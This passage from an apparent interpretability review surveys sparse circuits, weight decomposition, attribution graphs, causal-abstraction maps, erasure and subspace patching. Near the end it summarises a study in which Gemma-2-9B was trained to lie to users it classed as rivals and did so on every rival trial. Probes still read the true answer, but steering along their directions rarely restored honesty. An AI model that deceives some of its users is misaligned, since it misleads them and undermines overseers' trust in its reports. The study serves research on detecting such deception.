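In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent unneeded connections from forming. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task while every other unit stayed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with comparable loss on general code. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact network severely damaged the network's performance on the task.

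One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output. The four components involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Someone who decoded the type of quotation mark from the second unit could inspect every connection that leads from it.

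Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list is nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, although its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, which would be hard to interpret without knowing the task.

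Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers have found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Some units still serve several purposes. Fixing units at their average activation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model normally does. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the experiment and found that the small circuits can misrepresent the model's computation.

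The method also explains a new network rather than an existing one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with mappings between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The approach could eventually help explain existing models, but these results are preliminary.

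### Splitting weights by what they read and write

A third approach keeps the trained network and divides its weight matrices into simpler parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, approximate a matrix as a sum of components, each of which takes its input along one direction and writes its output along another. They tie each component to a feature in the residual stream, and the component counts only when that feature is active. To find connections between components, they calculate:

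```
interaction = average of (later component's gate × earlier component's output)
              × (earlier write direction · later read direction)
```

The gate is 1 when the later component is active and 0 otherwise. Two components therefore score zero if they are never active on the same token, even if their directions match perfectly, which rules out the simplest kind of interference.

To test whether the components were interpretable, the researchers showed a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The model succeeded 68 per cent of the time for a matrix from GPT-2 Small, 62 per cent for one from Gemma-2-2B and 57 per cent for one from Qwen-3-8B. With components from VPD, an earlier method that learns partly from the model's final output, the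 rates were 37, 20 and 22 per cent.

The components also allowed fairly precise edits. In Qwen, Cao and colleagues removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. The ratio of the change in that feature to the side effects on other features was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components. Edits using VPD's components were no better than random.

Decomposing all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small recovered components used in the "John and Mary" task, including those in the duplicate-token and induction heads that feed into an inhibition head. Deleting one pair of query and key components from the inhibition head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern, which is causal evidence for at least that part of the circuit. Some components were coarser than the task requires, such as one for any token that follows a name instead of the token after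 "John", and several are only partly understood.

The interaction score now depends on the chosen texts as well as the weights, because the gates and outputs come from running the model on those texts. A pair of components that is inactive throughout them scores zero, even if the two would interact on other texts.

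## Use that depends on context, is nonlinear or is spread over many readers

Suppose a variable a lies between 0 and 1, and the same layer also carries another signal, g. One unit adds a and g, another takes g alone, and the output is the difference between them:

```
output = relu(a + g) − relu(g)
```

When g is 10, the output is (a + 10) − 10, which is a. When g is −10, both units give zero, so the output is 0 whatever a is. In both cases the weight on a is 1 and a probe decodes a equally well. Between these extremes the gate is partly open. At g = −0.5, for example, the output stays at zero until a passes 0.5, and then equals a − 0.5.

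A fixed weight can pass a variable on for one input and block it for another, so whether the network uses the variable depends on the input. Suppose a unit receives a variable a and a second signal g, and passes a on when g is 10 but blocks it when g is −10. If g is 10 on one token in a thousand and −10 on the rest, replacing a with its average barely changes the average output, even though a completely determines the output on that one token. Someone who has the weights can at least find out that g feeds the same unit as a, and so knows to vary g too, whereas someone studying a brain may have no recording of g.

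The gated units in many newer models have this dependence built in, because they multiply one sum by a function of another, the gating sum. When that function is SiLU, a common choice, raising the first sum by 1 changes the unit's output by 4.97 if the gating sum is 5, and by −0.03 if it is −5.

### Attention and the other tokens

In attention, the softmax makes each token's influence depend on all the others. If a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 5 cuts this to under 5 per cent, although the first token and the head's weights are unchanged.

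This matters for the claim by Elhage and colleagues that no algorithmic mystery remains in their rewritten one-layer model. They described such models as tables of skip-trigrams, which are patterns made of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, such as "keep … in mind". Critics answered with a task that no such table can do but a one-layer transformer with only attention heads can:

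```
A C Q → T      A D Q → F
B C Q → F      B D Q → T
```

The current token is always Q, so a table of skip-trigrams can only add one number for the first token to another for the second. Let the number be a or b for the first token and c or d for the second, where a positive total favours T. The task requires a + c and b + d to be positive, so a + b + c + d must be positive. It also requires a + d and b + c to be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No table can satisfy both requirements, even with a constant added for Q.

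Two attention heads can make the output for C or D depend on whether A or B is present. When B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second token and writes T for C or F for D. The second head writes nothing when A is present and otherwise writes F for C or T for D. In the first head, the weights that connect C to T are the same for every string, but they affect the output only when B is absent.

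A real model could switch a head off in the same way. For example, a head might make related nouns more likely in news articles but attend strongly to programming keywords, from which it writes nothing. Its table of skip-trigrams would be the same for news and code, so someone who looked at one entry at a time would miss that the head does nothing in code. The critics concluded that researchers cannot understand weights without considering the text a model actually gets.

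Defenders of working from weights reasonably reply that an explanation based on one kind of text may fail on another, and that unusual inputs matter most for safety. One researcher studied a language model's components using only arithmetic expressions and found clear patterns. On the full range of training text, those components also did other things, often most of the time. The two positions are compatible, since the weights determine every possible interaction, and which of them occur depends on the text.

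### What a local derivative can show

The local derivative at a single input depends on the context. If J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to a layer's activations, a small step t along an encoding direction e changes the output by about t(Je). In the gating example, the derivative with respect to a is 1 when g is 10 and 0 when g is −10, even though the weight is the same in both cases.

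The derivative holds only near the activations where it was calculated. It can be close to zero for a variable that the network plainly uses:

| Later computation | Starting point | Local derivative | Effect of a larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: sigmoid(a) | a = 10 | 0.00005 | Moving a to −10 takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0 |
| Threshold: relu(a − 0.5) | a = 0.2 | 0 | Moving a to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.5 |
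| Exclusive-or: a + b − 2ab | b = 0 or b = 1 | 1 or −1 | Flipping a always flips the output |

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Its derivative with respect to a is large on every input, but the sign depends on b, so the average is zero if b is 0 and 1 equally often. Measured by that average, a would have no effect, although flipping a always changes the answer.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages in this way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text also spoil the average by contributing very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate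 steps of a model's reasoning better than the Jacobian lens did. But the result is one linear map per layer, so an effect that reverses with context can still cancel out.

Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the path from one value of a variable to another. For sigmoid(a), the average slope between −10 and 10 is about 0.05. Multiplying this by the distance of 20 gives the actual change of almost 1, even though the derivative at a = 10 is close to 0. Integrated gradients requires calculating the derivative at several points on the path, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

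### Nonlinear maps that fit any algorithm

A network may also encode a variable along a curve or in another arrangement that no single direction captures. Researchers can look for such variables with a method based on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changes inside the network have the same effects as matching changes inside the algorithm.

The method starts with an algorithm that has an intermediate variable, such as whether two items are equal. A reversible function, called an alignment map, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the full set back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Training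 adjusts the map to raise this score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
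- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to layers in a workable order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the assumptions let the map act as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and supply activations that later layers turn into that answer. In that case the map itself computes the algorithm, and the network does not have to contain the variable.

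Trained maps gave similar results. Sutter and colleagues studied a small network that took two pairs of items and judged whether both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, algorithms that first check a pair for equality fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. This seemed to show where the network stores the result of that check, but with nonlinear maps the algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the score passed 80 per cent.

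They also tested Pythia language models on the "John and Mary" task, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, and also fitted the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, learned the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

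One reply is to require that the map generalize. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting. Their language-model maps scored low on names that had not occurred in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best approached through generalization and prediction. They connect this question to an old dispute in philosophy, where critics objected that if any mapping is allowed, claims that a physical system implements a computation become trivial. Generalization is a sensible test but probably not a complete one, since the maps often did well on new examples that used familiar names.

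The other reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's progress more closely. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may partly learn the task too. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible kind of map, researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A model in which a map finds such an imitation could still encode the real variable nonlinearly.

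The theorem is most damaging to methods that train a map on the outcome of the intervention itself. A difference of means is estimated from activations and labels, with no information about what later layers do. If moving the activations along it changes the output as predicted, that result can't be an artifact of the fitting procedure. However, this simple method will miss variables whose encoding is nonlinear.

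### Activity that over-represents simple features

Researchers often choose which variables to examine by how much of a layer's activity they explain, which can also mislead. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to output two independent features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step computed each from a weighted sum of the same activations.

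Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over half the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clearly separated clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who relied on that plot would have missed the hard feature, which is half of what the network computes.

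Simple features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

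The bias is common but not universal. In one task, image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. In small networks, one combination of training methods slightly favoured the harder feature.

The interventions in this study fit the formula t(r·e) for a variable's effect on a reader. A tenfold difference in variance between two balanced yes-or-no features means the hard one moves the activations only about a third as far as the other. Adding a multiple of either feature's difference of means flipped the network's answer about that feature and, unless the push was very large, didn't change its answer about the other. Much smaller pushes were enough for the hard feature, so the network used the weak signal no less than the strong one.

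*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the consequences for neuroscience. By a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature. Causal tests do not fully solve the problem, because researchers usually test the features that their analysis has already found, and confirming that those features matter does not rule out others that the analysis missed.

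Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the information, but no simple probe could decode it. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and networks probably face pressure toward simpler codes. Still, the example shows that failing to decode a variable doesn't prove that a system isn't using it.

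### Many weak readers

A network can also use a variable through many readers, none of which depends on it noticeably. Suppose a variable raises the input of 1,000 active units by 0.01 each, and each unit passes its change to the same logit with a weight of 1. Together they raise the logit by 10, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 22,000. Removing any one unit would reduce that increase by only 0.01. If half the weights were −1, the total change would be zero.

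The sum therefore has to keep the signs, and cancellation is common, as Oskin's seven-to-one ratio of opposing to net contributions indicates. The Jacobian computes this sum automatically for a single input. Explaining the result when thousands of units contribute is much harder, as is telling which of the small products are interference weights. How serious these difficulties are depends on how concentrated use is in trained models.

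A model's behavior on a narrow task can depend on very few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons and setting all the others to their average activation preserved nearly all of the difference. Setting only those 200 to their average activation removed nearly all of it.

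Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they used as units the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the stream, instead of the activations of its neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours keeping different computations in different neurons. Nothing similar favours the individual entries of the output vector. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had assumed were necessary.

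The count covers only feed-forward neurons, so it leaves out the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb. It also applies only to the choice between two verb forms, and preserving everything a model predicts takes far more neurons.

### Neurons with one main job

Concentration is more useful if the few neurons that matter are also easy to describe. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

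According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started from one idea and expanded. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The figure of 90 per cent is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

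The essay also reinterprets a well-known piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, he and Olah mistook information that was present for information the network used, even though they had all the weights.

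Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier units drove it and which later ones used it. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest, but some had several.

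The sparsity looks less impressive across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that is active on every token in the model they tested. Counting it raised the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8 to 18 per cent.

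These results are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, since that circuit has to preserve only one choice, while the larger sets have to preserve the prediction of every token. It may be practical to find and inspect most of a variable's readers if it affects one kind of choice, but this may not be practical if it slightly adjusts many predictions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by the inputs that activate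 it, this neuron seems to do unrelated things, but its contribution is the same. (Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its write-out vector.)

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Recall of a fact may therefore be spread over many readers and still be traceable, but testing those readers one at a time would understate how much the model relies on them.

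Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among feed-forward neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, a probe direction in the stream can still have small products with many neurons unrelated to the variable, even though features don't overlap among the neurons themselves.

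### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs combine the weights with the activations from a single prompt, which makes the contributions of many readers manageable. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and save the attention patterns and the scaling factors from normalization.
2. Build a replacement model in which transcoder features stand in for the feed-forward layers, with an error term for whatever they fail to reproduce.
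3. Hold the saved patterns, scaling factors and error terms fixed. The path from one active feature to the input of a later one then involves only multiplication by known numbers.
4. Calculate each connection, called an edge, with the formula below.
5. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output.

```
edge = source's activation × (source's write-out vector, carried along the fixed paths) · target's read-in vector
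```

Before the last step, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from constants and error terms. To include a probe's variable, a researcher can use the variable's encoding direction as the write-out vector and the distance the variable moves the activations as the source's activation.

Arora and colleagues do much the same with the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoders' errors. Their replacement model gives the same output as the original on the prompt, but they treat its nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when they trace contributions backward. Gated units need an extra rule because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it gives 6 for each and 12 in total. Halving both restores the correct total. This rule is a convention for dividing credit and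 does not follow from the weights alone.

The method found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps in answering questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. One such step is getting from the city to the state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

The fixed multipliers make the arithmetic exact, but they also hide some kinds of use. In the gating example with g = 10, both units are active, so the output splits into a + g − g. The graph attributes the output entirely to a, although a would have had no effect if g had been −10. Fixing the attention patterns also hides use. For example, the information about the previous token that guides an induction head's attention gets no edge through the head, even though the head would have attended elsewhere without it.

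An attribution graph shows exactly how the replacement model produced one output under fixed conditions. It may not predict what happens when someone changes a variable, because attention heads can then attend to other tokens and units can cross their thresholds. For that reason, Arora and colleagues use the replacement model only to choose neurons, and test their circuits on the original model.

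## Erasing and patching directions in trained models

The calculations described so far predict what would happen if a variable changed, whereas erasure and patching intervene on the network as it runs. Erasure removes the directions from which a probe can decode a variable, and the researcher then checks whether the network performs worse. Subspace patching replaces only the component of the activations along a direction with its value from another input. Both methods come closer than probing to testing whether the network uses the variable, but the results depend heavily on the choice of direction.

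### Erasing a variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which properties of a word BERT, an early transformer, uses to predict words. To erase each property, they used iterative null-space projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe for the property, then projected the activations onto the null space of the probe's weights, which removed the information that probe used. They trained a new probe on the projected activations and repeated the process until a probe's accuracy was at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label.

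Deleting hundreds of directions can harm a network even if they have nothing to do with the property. As a control, they therefore deleted the same number of random directions. These are some of their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random deletion |
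|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could predict it well. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

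Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations. The control supports this only weakly, because deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. They also gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

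The result for phrases is also limited, because only the word-prediction layer comes after the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. BERT could also see the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid the words, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random deletions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from context.

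INLP deletes probe directions, which can differ from encoding directions. In the earlier example, a layer holds (a + b, b), a reader adds the two activations to get a + 2b, and the perfect probe for a is (1, −1). Projecting out the probe direction turns the layer into (a/2 + b, a/2 + b). The reader's output is still a + 2b, so a researcher who stopped here would wrongly conclude that the reader doesn't use a. But a fresh probe can still partly predict a, so INLP also deletes the direction (1, 1), which destroys b along with a.

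Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP modifies the activations randomly and that two alternatives are more targeted. Mean projection deletes the component along the difference of means. In the example this leaves (0, b), which removes a but also part of b. LEACE subtracts the encoding direction multiplied by the probe's output, which leaves (b, b). The reader then outputs 2b, as it would if a were zero. All these methods only stop linear probes from recovering the variable, so a nonlinear reader might still recover it.

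### Patching a direction that normal inputs leave silent

Let h be a layer's activations on the current input, h′ its activations on another input, and v a direction of length 1. Subspace patching replaces h with:

```
h + (v · h′ − v · h) v
```

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that such a direction can succeed by creating a path that the network doesn't normally use. A three-unit network based on theirs shows how:

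```
hidden layer = (x, 0, x)        output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

The first unit varies with x, but its output weight is zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output. Patching along the normalized sum of the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, to change x to x′ adds (x′ − x)/2 to both units, because the factor 1/√2 enters once in measuring the difference and again in adding it back. Since the second unit's output weight is 2, the output rises by x′ − x, to exactly x′.

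If x is 1 and x′ is 5, the layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The third unit still holds the old value. Replacing the variable on its normal path would give the same output, but here the change came through the second unit, which is zero on every normal input. Patching either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant, and they prove that mixing the two equally gives the strongest effect.

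They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 sits between the inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, and the mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, and has no known role in the task. Its write-out weights map 3,072 activations to 768 dimensions, so their null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in this layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched along each direction with and without its null-space part. (For the stream, they used the null space of the mover heads' query weights.)

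| Patch | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

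The lead is the difference between the two names' logits, so a reduction above 100 per cent means the wrong name overtakes the right one on average. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the direction's null-space part, which no later component can read. Patching the whole layer, which transfers all its information about position, slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the direction's null-space part.

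Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, trained a new direction, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even stronger than before, so it seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer has learned.

The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the researchers trained a direction to switch one answer to the other. Patching along these directions had a strong effect, which disappeared when the researchers removed the directions' null-space parts. Patching the whole feed-forward layer did almost nothing. For every patch along a direction, a simple edit to the layer's write-out weights has the same effect on the layer's output at that token. This may explain why other researchers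 could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common because any feed-forward layer between two communicating components takes in the information they exchange, and its output weights can usually produce any direction in the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and chooses subspaces by how independent they are of one another rather than by the size of their effect.

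### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the variable. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is not perpendicular to the null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector has only 20 per cent of the original effect, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

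The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 40 per cent, so in this network the test ranks the two in the wrong order. But the low figures come from using the shortened vectors without rescaling them. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescaled them to length 1. They expect this to make the discrepancy worse, but in this network it restores the full effect for both directions. Because there is only one output, the parts of any two directions outside the null space differ only in length and sign, so the example can't separate good directions from bad ones. It is still a fair objection to the test as a definition, but it doesn't explain away the result in GPT-2, where the layer has many outputs.

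Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no reason to expect natural variation in activations to stay outside the null space of later weights. They call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", and would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

They also doubt the experiments. One direction flips 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets over 90 per cent right, which looks to them like a failure to find anything. Measuring the reduction in a logit difference can also exaggerate small changes. If a patch lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect is still large for a single component, because several heads write the position signal and several others read it. Their critics' objection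 to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return the other answer.

Makelov and colleagues can use the weights to prove that the null-space part of their direction has no effect on any later component. The weights also support Wu and colleagues, because the null space takes up at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions, so almost any direction will have a large part in it. The weights alone aren't enough to identify dormant directions, because dormancy depends on how far real inputs move the activations along a direction.

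In the three-unit network, the encoding direction of x is (1, 0, 1). Its product with the output weights is 1, all of it from the third unit, which correctly shows both that the network uses x and which path it takes. The learned direction gives the right total effect but through the wrong path. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, a learned direction would also lead to the wrong conclusion about use, because transferring all of the layer's position information did not move the answer toward the other name. Makelov and colleagues therefore have the better case about what that layer normally does, even if their null-space test isn't a good general definition.

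Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) later replaced the null-space test with a comparison to patching the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, they prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest would move the output in the opposite direction. For example, suppose another input changes the state by (1, 0) and the output equals the second activation. Patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by ½, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −½.

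A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will favour such directions. In the final state of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Copying the whole state at that point is equivalent to replacing the input, so the excess can't measure how much the network normally uses sentiment. Training directions to match the whole state's effect, rather than to maximize the change, removed most of the excess. By this standard, the effect of Makelov and colleagues' good direction in the residual stream is also somewhat inflated, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 for the whole stream. The standard can fail when two active paths cancel, because the whole-state effect can then be zero.

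### Reading and steering come apart

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is rarely the best for steering. Other studies from 2026 include more extreme cases.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earned rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and it ended up lying on every rival trial in the evaluation. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial still decoded the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

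Adding this probe's direction to the residual stream made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical stream vector. A second probe was worse at detecting the truth, but its direction steered the model better. Jayabahu trained it only on trials with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. On rival trials it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards at the final layer. In a version of the model that lied because its prompt told it to, pushing along this second direction at layer 32 moved the rate of truthful answers between 16 and 93 per cent when the bit was 1, compared with between 37 and 52 per cent for the better truth probe's direction. When the bit was 0, the better probe's direction produced no truthful answers, so its effect may have been a bias toward answering 1.

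Jayabahu also tried to erase the bit. Projecting out the better probe's direction left the lying unchanged, but a fresh probe could still decode the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions with INLP never reduced decoding to the level of probes trained on shuffled labels. Because the erasure failed, the unchanged lying is not evidence that the model doesn't use the bit. Copying the whole state from another run flipped the answers, but it also replaced everything else in the state, including whether the user was an ally.

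Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, a probe trained on ordinary causal questions recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9 per cent of the time in each of eight models. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

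Researchers compared Qwen2.5 7B's activations for a question with those for the same question with cause and effect swapped, and found the main direction in which they differed. Erasing this direction removed 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. This is evidence that later computation depends on the direction, but perhaps not because it encodes the answer. The researchers had chosen the direction to capture as much of the difference in activations as possible, and LEACE, which targets only the answer label, removed just 22 per cent of the difference in predictions.

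Changing the activations along the direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole last-token state from a matched common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. But this was at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where copying the state comes close to copying the other question's answer.

Changing the form of the question worked much better. Qwen2.5 7B was right 98.8 per cent of the time when it chose between two labelled options for the direction of causation, compared with 26.3 per cent for ordinary yes-or-no questions. This suggests that the model can use the information for one kind of answer and largely fail to use it for another. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe may partly track the form of the question, and it transferred poorly between differently worded templates.

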